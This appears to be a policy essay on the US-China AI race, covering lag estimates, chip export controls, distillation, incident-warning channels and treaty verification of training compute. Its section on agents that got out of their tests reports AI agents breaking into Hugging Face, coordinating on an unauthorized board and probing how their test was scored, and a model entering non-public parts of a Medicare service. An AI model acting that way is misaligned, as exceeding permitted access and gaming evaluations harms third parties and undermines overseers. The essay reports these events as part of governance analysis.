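| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, combined index | 2023 onward | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
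| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, same index | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | V4 Pro and American models, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, all fields | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking | June 2026 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 against closed models, hacking | April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

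CAISI borrows its method from exam statistics. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that

P(model i solves task j) = σ(θi − δj)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. CAISI finds the abilities that best fit all the results and puts them on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro got 800 and GPT-5.5, from the American company OpenAI, got 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

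DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old, and the choice of tests explains most of the difference from CAISI's figure. In one mathematics contest, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both solved 96 percent of the problems. On an unpublished CAISI test that requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI's figure is more reliable because it chose its tests before it saw any results, although it works for a government with a stake in the answer. Epoch AI, a private group, estimates a similar lag.

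Some analysts give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg's research arm estimated it at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. This percentage can shrink even if the lag in months stays the same, because tests can become too easy to separate the best models, as that mathematics contest did.

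Counting in months has problems too, because companies release models at intervals and a Chinese score usually falls between two American ones. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, got about 139 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024, at about 137, and its o1 of December 2024, at about 143. R1 was therefore either four months or one month behind, depending on which model is used for comparison. The commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines through both countries' results, as CAISI does. The same gap can also look larger in points than in months, because a model can match a closed one from four months ago and still score well below the newest. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The open-weight models that were four months behind were also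 8 points behind, which is about seven months of progress at that rate.

Model rankings change much faster than the measured lag between Chinese and American models. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, placed K3 third in the world. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 47 points on the firm's index, while the American company Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports these scores and notes that the firm had recently added tests on which Chinese models did worse. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, was six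 to seven months behind, and suggests that the lag could grow to nine months.

### Chips and data centers

The two countries are much further apart in computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same ratio for the two countries as a whole, including chips that their leading labs do not use.

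American policy aims to keep the gap wide. Washington already restricted sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, but those companies could rent time on the same chips in third countries. Commerce Department officials had advised that selling computing time did not count as an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 blocked much of this remote access.

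Suppliers of the controlled chips now need a license if they know that a data center, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that linked data centers count together, and that the rule can cover chips already installed if their owner later rents them to Chinese customers. Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. Officials think chips sent to those countries may be diverted,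 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule may face legal challenges because the department had earlier supported a bill to give it this power. Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and also calls itself Z.ai, had delayed releases because it did not have enough chips. The report came about a week after the rule took effect, too soon to measure the rule's impact.

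Washington is also organizing its suppliers. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, had signed a declaration promising to act together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American supply-chain initiative that began in December 2025. Asked about the declaration, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings (VOA, 2026). In July China had launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 37 members. An editorial in The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, points out that Pax Silica is not binding and that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent. China could therefore retaliate against chip controls by restricting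 mineral exports, but this would not give its labs the chips they lack.

### Why the follower stays close

Chinese labs are less far behind than their limited computing power would suggest. The Institute for Progress calculates from past growth in capability and computing that a sixteenfold advantage in computing should give a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese labs win back about 6.5 of those months by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. On 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively, but several leading Chinese labs deny that it explains their progress. ChinaTalk thinks the Chinese gain somewhat more than 6.5 months, because followers can also copy published techniques, buy training data more cheaply a few months later and sometimes steal secrets.

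If these estimates are right, China stays close partly because the United States keeps advancing. Chinese labs would have less to copy if American labs slowed down, and would have to rely more on their own chips. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same, American labs that gave up half their computing power would lose only about three months of their 13-month lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down without an agreement and still stay ahead, although estimates of how much distillation helps vary a good deal.

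American labs are trying to stop the copying. They now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around the new defenses. Someone who uses a model to write software can still see the code and most of the steps the model takes, which are useful training material even without the full reasoning.

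Other supposed Chinese advantages, in electricity and talent, look weaker on inspection. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by the AI policy researcher Qian, argues that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the chips to turn the extra power into computing. It also cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin working at American institutions in 2019; 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. However, DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on Huawei's processors, and if Huawei could make enough good ones, American chip controls would matter much less.

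### What each side's models could do to the other

Countries with unequal models and chips may still be able to hurt each other badly, just as China's smaller nuclear arsenal could still destroy American cities. In July the British and American testing centers tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network, a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful closed models finished in six and seven. In a separate test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The results appear in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

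So a Chinese model could sometimes break into a small, poorly protected company by itself, and an American one could do it more often and against harder targets. But the simulated network had no defenders, and a country's exposure depends on its defenses as well as its rival's tools. Relying on a rival's technology also creates exposure. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, use Chinese models on servers they control, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026).

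### The leader's objection and the follower's

Daley, who drew lessons for AI from the test-ban talks, thinks that a government expecting a long-lasting monopoly has no incentive to accept monitoring, because warning a rival of what it is building would weaken its advantage. A government that is behind objects instead that a freeze would make its inferiority permanent, which was one reason Moscow rejected the American proposal to freeze missile numbers in 1964. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued on a panel that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. On this account, the present gap is awkward for both sides, because Washington has a lead it wants to protect and Beijing still hopes to catch up.

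American officials and executives describe the lead as valuable and easily lost. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, calls the gap "narrow and fragile". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, and should therefore make that lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody gave her a clear answer. If no lead is ever enough, widening it does not make an agreement more likely.

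One reply is that a lead of months is too insecure to justify refusing monitoring. Daley himself finds mutual warning plausible where neither government expects a small lead to last. On Epoch AI's figures, Chinese labs have matched every American advance since 2023 within 14 months, and usually within about seven, so a monopoly on any particular capability would have been brief. But a lag that stays constant in months can still grow in capability. At the current rate of progress, seven months is about 8 points on Epoch AI's index. If AI systems doubled the speed of AI research, it would be 16 points, and the leader could reach a decisive capability before the follower caught up. Anyone who expects that will refuse monitoring as readily with a seven-month lead as with a two-year one. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether leads compound, and the present size of the gap is little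 evidence either way.

### Equal limits from unequal positions

Another reply is that the INF Treaty took both sides from unequal numbers to zero, and an AI agreement could ban an activity in the same way. ChinaTalk mentions limits on using AI to automate AI research as one proposal for slowing down the American labs, and a ban on the practice would apply equally to countries that were good at it and countries that were not. But the INF missiles were a small part of either arsenal. Automated research may be what both countries' labs value most, so they would give up much more under this ban.

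A ceiling above zero is harder still. The obvious candidate is a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it depends on chips and data centers that inspectors could count. But Epoch AI's estimates show that the same amount of computing produces a better model every year.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
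|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Two countries under the same cap on training compute could end up with quite unequal models. If the two governments had set a cap in 2023 at the amount used for GPT-4, Moonshot could have trained Kimi K2 Thinking with a fifth of that allowance and beaten GPT-4 by almost 20 points. GPT-5 also scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but the differences are too large to be mere error.

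The negotiators could lower the cap every year or so, but each revision would require a new negotiation, and whichever side was gaining would have a reason to wait. Missile forces changed slowly enough for START I to run for fifteen years. An AI agreement based on the July 2026 rankings, in which K3 was third, would have looked out of date by September.

Daley's proposal would let each government build what it liked, but would require it to declare training runs above a certain size in advance and accept monitoring of them. The programs need not be equal, as long as each government fears being surprised by the other. The burden would still be unequal. China would have to reveal how few advanced chips its labs have, and the United States would lose more of the advantage of surprise because it is ahead.

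### Measurements that would settle it

The published lags probably understate the American lead, because Epoch AI dates models by public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese labs seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the gap for this reason. A better comparison would test each country's strongest internal models on the same unpublished tasks, chosen in advance by people from both countries. A useful measure of exposure would be how often each side's models can break into networks with working defenses.

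Without such tests, the American restrictions of autumn 2026 can serve as a rough experiment. If the Institute for Progress is right about chips and distillation, China's lag should grow from about seven months toward 13 as models trained under the new restrictions appear. If the lag is still about seven months at the end of 2027, Chinese labs depend less on American chips and models than the Institute thinks, and the two countries are closer to equal than a ratio of 16 to 1 suggests.

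## Whether Washington and Beijing fear the same thing from AI

Gorbachev accepted much larger cuts than Reagan under the INF Treaty, partly because he wanted to be rid of a danger. If Washington and Beijing both feared the same disaster from AI, the American lead in AI might also matter less. But people in the two countries have four different dangers in mind. A company could lose control of its own system. Terrorists or criminals could use a model to hack a power grid or make a biological weapon. A mistaken machine judgment could start a war or widen one. And one country could fall so far behind that the other dictated terms to it. Caution about any of the first three dangers can slow a country's efforts to avoid the fourth.

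### What each government says it fears

American officials talk most about the race. "Whoever wins SI wins," President Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026, using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled the AI talks with China, said the same day that the United States must stay ahead. He added that AI-based attacks came from foreign models, mostly Chinese, and that American labs were the best defense, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). Bessent was wrong about where attacks came from, since agents built by OpenAI had broken into another company that July.

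Chinese statements emphasize control more. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks together and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The published remarks do not specify the risks. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026), an American defense journal, cites a 2021 Chinese position paper on military AI that listed strategic miscalculation and escalation among the dangers. The essay also points out that Beijing worries about the security of the Communist Party's rule, a fear that Washington has no reason to share. China also wants to win, and its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

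The two governments' fears are most alike on misuse. When they agreed in May to hold talks, both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs getting AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at a Beijing university, has published a warning that rivals who distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, a danger that American specialists also recognize.

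### Agents that got out of their tests

Several incidents in 2026 made these dangers less hypothetical. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

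OpenAI has also said that in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The military example is the most alarming and the least documented. According to the War on the Rocks essay, Washington and Beijing came close to war in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, because of a false intelligence report that AI had produced. The essay gives no further details, and an earlier account of a near-war, in 1983, looked less serious after a historian searched the Soviet bloc's files.

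Some AI developers are now asking for a slower pace. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", first inside companies, then among companies and governments, and finally with China. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, reposted his essay and called for an urgent pause.

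Companies leading the AI race may have commercial reasons to want it slowed. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, thinks the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the race made this suspicion much harder to hold. She is probably right that the people raising the alarm are sincere. Still, they run laboratories rather than governments, and the physicists who opposed missile defense in the 1980s mattered because Gorbachev listened to them.

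Trump has not voiced the same alarm. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed watching, and said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, provided they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. In his published remarks in Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination on safety and did not mention slowing development.

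### What the two governments have agreed

Before 2026, the last official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls them a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The same year, the two countries agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They held no official AI talks for two years after Geneva. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), a deputy director at the Tsinghua center, found this gap remarkable given how many incidents the most advanced systems had caused. Xiao was writing after Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that May to resume talks.

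On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent left American chip export controls out of the proposal, and by the next day Beijing had not said whether it would accept, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their texts, printed together in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word. The White House said the next exchange would be "by" November, and the Chinese text said "in" November. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but the Chinese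 text still called it AI. Neither text defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and that they had agreed on a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list either of those topics. Sharing test methods would also be a modest step, because each government would learn how the other tests its models but not what the tests found or whether anyone had run them.

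The channel was not working when the leaders met. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing people who had spoken to Reuters, reports that Bessent and He discussed it in September, but that by 16 November it was not yet operational and senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly. On 17 November neither government had announced a separate date for the dialogue's next session, and nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

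The Shenzhen meeting also produced an understanding about military AI, known mainly from Bessent's CNBC interview the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA, and Xinhua's account has only Xi's general remark about human control. Trump told reporters in Shenzhen that he and Xi favored safeguards on at least a minimal basis. Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. As of 28 November, neither government had explained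 how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

None of these arrangements includes verification. The War on the Rocks essay says the dialogue and the channel have no verification or means of enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI work. The Shenzhen understanding has no published text, and so no published verification clause.

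### Compared with 1983 to 1987

Reagan's diary and Gorbachev's private remarks show that both leaders held the fear themselves. Only public remarks are available for Trump and Xi, and later documents may change the picture. Xi may well worry about losing control of AI, since his officials keep raising it, while Trump sounds mostly confident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, says Trump's belief in the American lead gives him more room to approve the talks. Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A leader who talks because he feels safe may agree to a hotline, but he has little reason to let Chinese officials into an American laboratory.

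The fears also have to concern the same event. Andropov and Reagan both feared a nuclear war that neither had chosen, even though Moscow thought most about the Pershings and Washington about its allies. On AI, each side tends to see the danger in the other's industry. Bessent calls Chinese models dangerous. According to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by ThePrint, the Chinese side has asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models well enough. Both complaints have some basis, since Chinese companies publish powerful models that anyone can download, and the agents that escaped their tests in 2026 were American.

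An agreement is worth most where the rival's restraint would reduce the danger, and here the four dangers differ.

| Danger | Main source | What the rival's restraint would change |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A country's own labs first, then the rival's | Little for Washington, more for Beijing, because American systems are further ahead |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Any capable model, above all one that anyone can download | A good deal for Washington if Chinese labs stopped publishing such models, something for Beijing |
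| Military accident | Both armed forces | A great deal for both |
| Losing the race | The rival's success | Almost everything, but each would rather the other stopped first |

Moscow feared the Pershing missiles, and only Washington could remove them. Loss of control of AI is different, because a government can order its own laboratories to stop without its rival's agreement. Wagman argues that neither government will do so while it expects the other to continue in secret. The rival's restraint therefore matters indirectly, because each government fears losing the race. The argument is stronger for China than for the United States, which ChinaTalk estimates could slow down considerably on its own and stay ahead.

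The fear of a military accident is the closest match to the 1980s. Neither government wants a machine to start a war, and each would be safer if the other kept people in charge. But a rule requiring human involvement is easy to satisfy on paper, because an officer who approves every machine recommendation within seconds is still formally involved. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Liao also says that nobody has worked out concrete scenarios in which AI errors start or prolong a war. Soviet officers in 1983, by contrast, could point to particular NATO exercises that looked like preparations for an attack.

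### Whether it would take a disaster

Liao expects AI mistakes to go on killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", though he would much rather governments prepared first. Many people concerned with AI safety call such an event a warning shot, meaning an accident bad enough to change policy but not so bad that people can't recover from it.

The history of inspections gives this argument limited support. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was as clear a warning as the two superpowers ever had. Within a year they had a hotline and a partial test ban, but Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections in the same period. It took another twenty-five years and a different Soviet leader, Gorbachev, before American inspectors entered Soviet missile bases in 1988. Chernobyl does not explain Gorbachev's acceptance of inspection in principle, because he had accepted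 it before the accident. A warning shot can evidently speed up agreement on communication, but Washington and Beijing have already agreed on that without one.

An AI disaster could also be hard to distinguish from an attack. In November, Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He found it unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. Chernobyl was clearly an accident, but a country hit by an AI-driven blackout might suspect an attack and conclude that it needed to speed up its own AI development.

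Wagman would settle the warning signs beforehand. Her list includes rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, unusual jumps in computing, and practices that make it harder to see what a system is doing. If the agreed signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified work. This avoids negotiating a permanent speed limit, but it would probably bind the United States first. American labs are ahead, so most of the signs would appear there before China, and OpenAI's agents have already tried to interfere with a test. An administration that opposes anything to "stifle" AI would have to accept a pause while Chinese labs caught up.

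Others think reciprocal warning is worth having even if nothing more follows. The War on the Rocks essay treats the AI channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. The United States used the 1963 hotline to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two superpowers agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centers' work to cyber incidents. Such measures are easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing data on its forces under a European agreement. But that June, after inspections had ended, Russia and the United States agreed to keep warning each other of missile launches. Warnings lasted longer than inspections, perhaps because they revealed less and because failing to give one endangered both countries.

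For AI, a warning system would deal mainly with accidents that look like attacks. It would do little about criminals and would not stop a laboratory from losing control of a model. It also depends on officials who can interpret the information they receive. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that if leaders give their approval but agencies cannot evaluate models and define thresholds, the result is "a channel rather than a process".

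A government might also hesitate to report its own country's failure, as Moscow did after Chernobyl, or might not know about it in time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese company, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing until a week after the attack ended.

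## Whether AI rules could be checked without giving away secrets

Washington and Beijing could warn each other about AI accidents without letting anyone into a laboratory. But if they agreed to limit AI development, each would want evidence that the other was complying. Under START, inspectors could count warheads without learning how they worked. It is harder to inspect a data center without revealing other secrets, because the chips that train a new model may also serve customers, analyze intelligence or run military software.

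Most proposals start from training compute, which depends on equipment that takes up space and uses electricity. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what governments could verify now or soon: how much computing power a developer has, how it divides that power between training and running finished models, roughly where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed rules on safety testing.

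### From a register of chips to a challenge visit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that sees AI far smarter than people as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require approval for runs above 10²². They concede that no government has the will to adopt it, but its inspection procedures could work with higher limits.

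Each government would first have 120 days to register every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and governments would update it every 90 days. Smaller groups could be left out because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

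Inspectors would then compare the register with the machines. They could put tamper-evident seals on the cabinets, as the IAEA does with nuclear material, so that they could tell on a later visit whether anyone had removed a chip. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and would have to treat a broken chip as working until officials certified its destruction.

Inspectors could run other checks between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses inspecting chips by video, requiring a buyer to return a particular chip at short notice, and measuring how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a reply arrives within two milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is at most about 200 kilometers away. The chip's owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a fast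 reply shows that the chip is near the server, provided nobody has copied the secret key that identifies the chip.

None of this shows what the chips are doing, so inspectors would also need logs that the operator can't alter. A computer can calculate a fingerprint for any file, which is a short string of characters that comes out different if anyone edits the file. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would tap the cables into and out of a cluster of chips and fingerprint everything that passed through them. In principle, the operator could keep the data while the inspectors held only the fingerprints. If the operator later produced a record, the inspectors could use its fingerprint to check whether it was the original. They would still have to find out whether the recorded work was allowed, which the paper doesn't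 address.

Inspectors could check an operator's declarations by repeating some of the work. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that the operator and the inspectors each bring computers they trust, rerun parts of the declared work on both sets, and compare the results under controls that keep them confidential. In MIRI's version of the design, the operator commits to its records before the inspectors choose a random sample, so it cannot alter the parts they are about to check. The rerun would take place on machines with no outside connection.

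An invented example shows how much repetition this takes. A run lasts 100 days, and the operator records it as 2,400 one-hour segments. In 5 percent of them it secretly used the chips for something else and made up the records. If inspectors rerun n segments, the chance that they hit at least one false record is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If the operator falsified 5 percent of the records, rerunning 60 randomly chosen segments would have about a 95 percent chance of catching it and would take 2.5 percent of the original computing. If the operator falsified only 1 percent, 60 reruns would catch it 45 percent of the time, and the inspectors would need about 300 for a 95 percent chance. With one-minute segments, those 300 reruns would take about 0.2 percent of the original computing. Sampling could therefore check a run with little computing, as long as the records cover all the chips.

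Finding hidden chips would require challenge inspections. Under the MIRI draft, a government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. No country would receive more than 20 such visits a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each visit by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, much as Stalin's 1946 proposal would have allowed. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft cites as its model, gives the accused government no such veto.

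### A run of 10²⁶ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took a little under 10²⁶ operations and training Grok 4 took five times that amount. An H100 chip can do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision the draft uses for counting. Chips are idle much of the time because of delays in receiving data and coordinating with each other, so a useful rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ is reasonable. At that rate, one chip would complete about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A run of 10²⁶ operations in that time would therefore need some 29,000 chips, which would have cost about $900 million in 2025.

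Each H100 draws 700 watts, so the chips alone would use about 20 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment would add to that. From outside, such a site is a large building with an electrical substation, heavy power lines and cooling machinery that shows up in infrared images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites of around 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to be difficult below 100. A government that wanted to hide the run could divide it among 29 sites of 1,000 chips each, though the sites would have to work together over long distances. Scher and colleagues' draft would ban research on how to do this well.

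A satellite could find a data center but not show whether its chips were training a model or simulating the climate. Software can often distinguish the two from power use and network traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports tests in which software identified training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, though the operators were not trying to disguise their work. Even at that accuracy, false alarms would be common. If 50 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs and the software misclassified 5 percent of both the training runs and the other jobs, it would flag about 95 jobs, about half of them wrongly.

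An inspector inside would learn much more. Daley, who wrote about the test-ban talks and AI, lists what checks on a single run could reveal: how quickly a country can gather computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable process. Stricter rules, such as a ban on certain research, would expose more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to enforce such a ban. Inspectors would review all the code used in training and examine the training data, and software would scan what users typed into finished models and what came back. These checks would reveal most of what an American company wants to keep from a Chinese competitor.

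Chinese laboratories would have a different secret to protect. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A complete register would show Washington how many were smuggled, who has them, and how few chips some Chinese laboratories own. Beijing might refuse for the same reason Khrushchev probably did in 1962.

### Why some researchers are hopeful

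Baker (2023) gave an early version of the hopeful case in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He thought preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying AI rules to levels that governments had managed in nuclear arms control. Chip owners might object to disclosing where their data centers were, for example, but the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear bases were. The preparation would consist of research on inspecting chips without exposing their contents, and a limited system that governments could expand later. The strongest nuclear verification systems had grown out of weaker ones, and inspectors had visited medium-range missile bases before long-range ones.

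The MIRI draft relies on precedent even more heavily. It pairs most of its clauses with an older treaty.

| Clause in the draft | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Limit on the size of a training run | The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests |
| Register of sites and chips | START's exchange of data on missile sites |
| Continuous monitoring of chip factories | Portal monitoring under the INF Treaty |
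| Data on what the chips are doing | START's exchange of flight-test telemetry |
| No interference with national technical means | The SALT agreements and later missile treaties |
| Challenge inspections | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Protection of industrial secrets | IAEA safeguards agreements |

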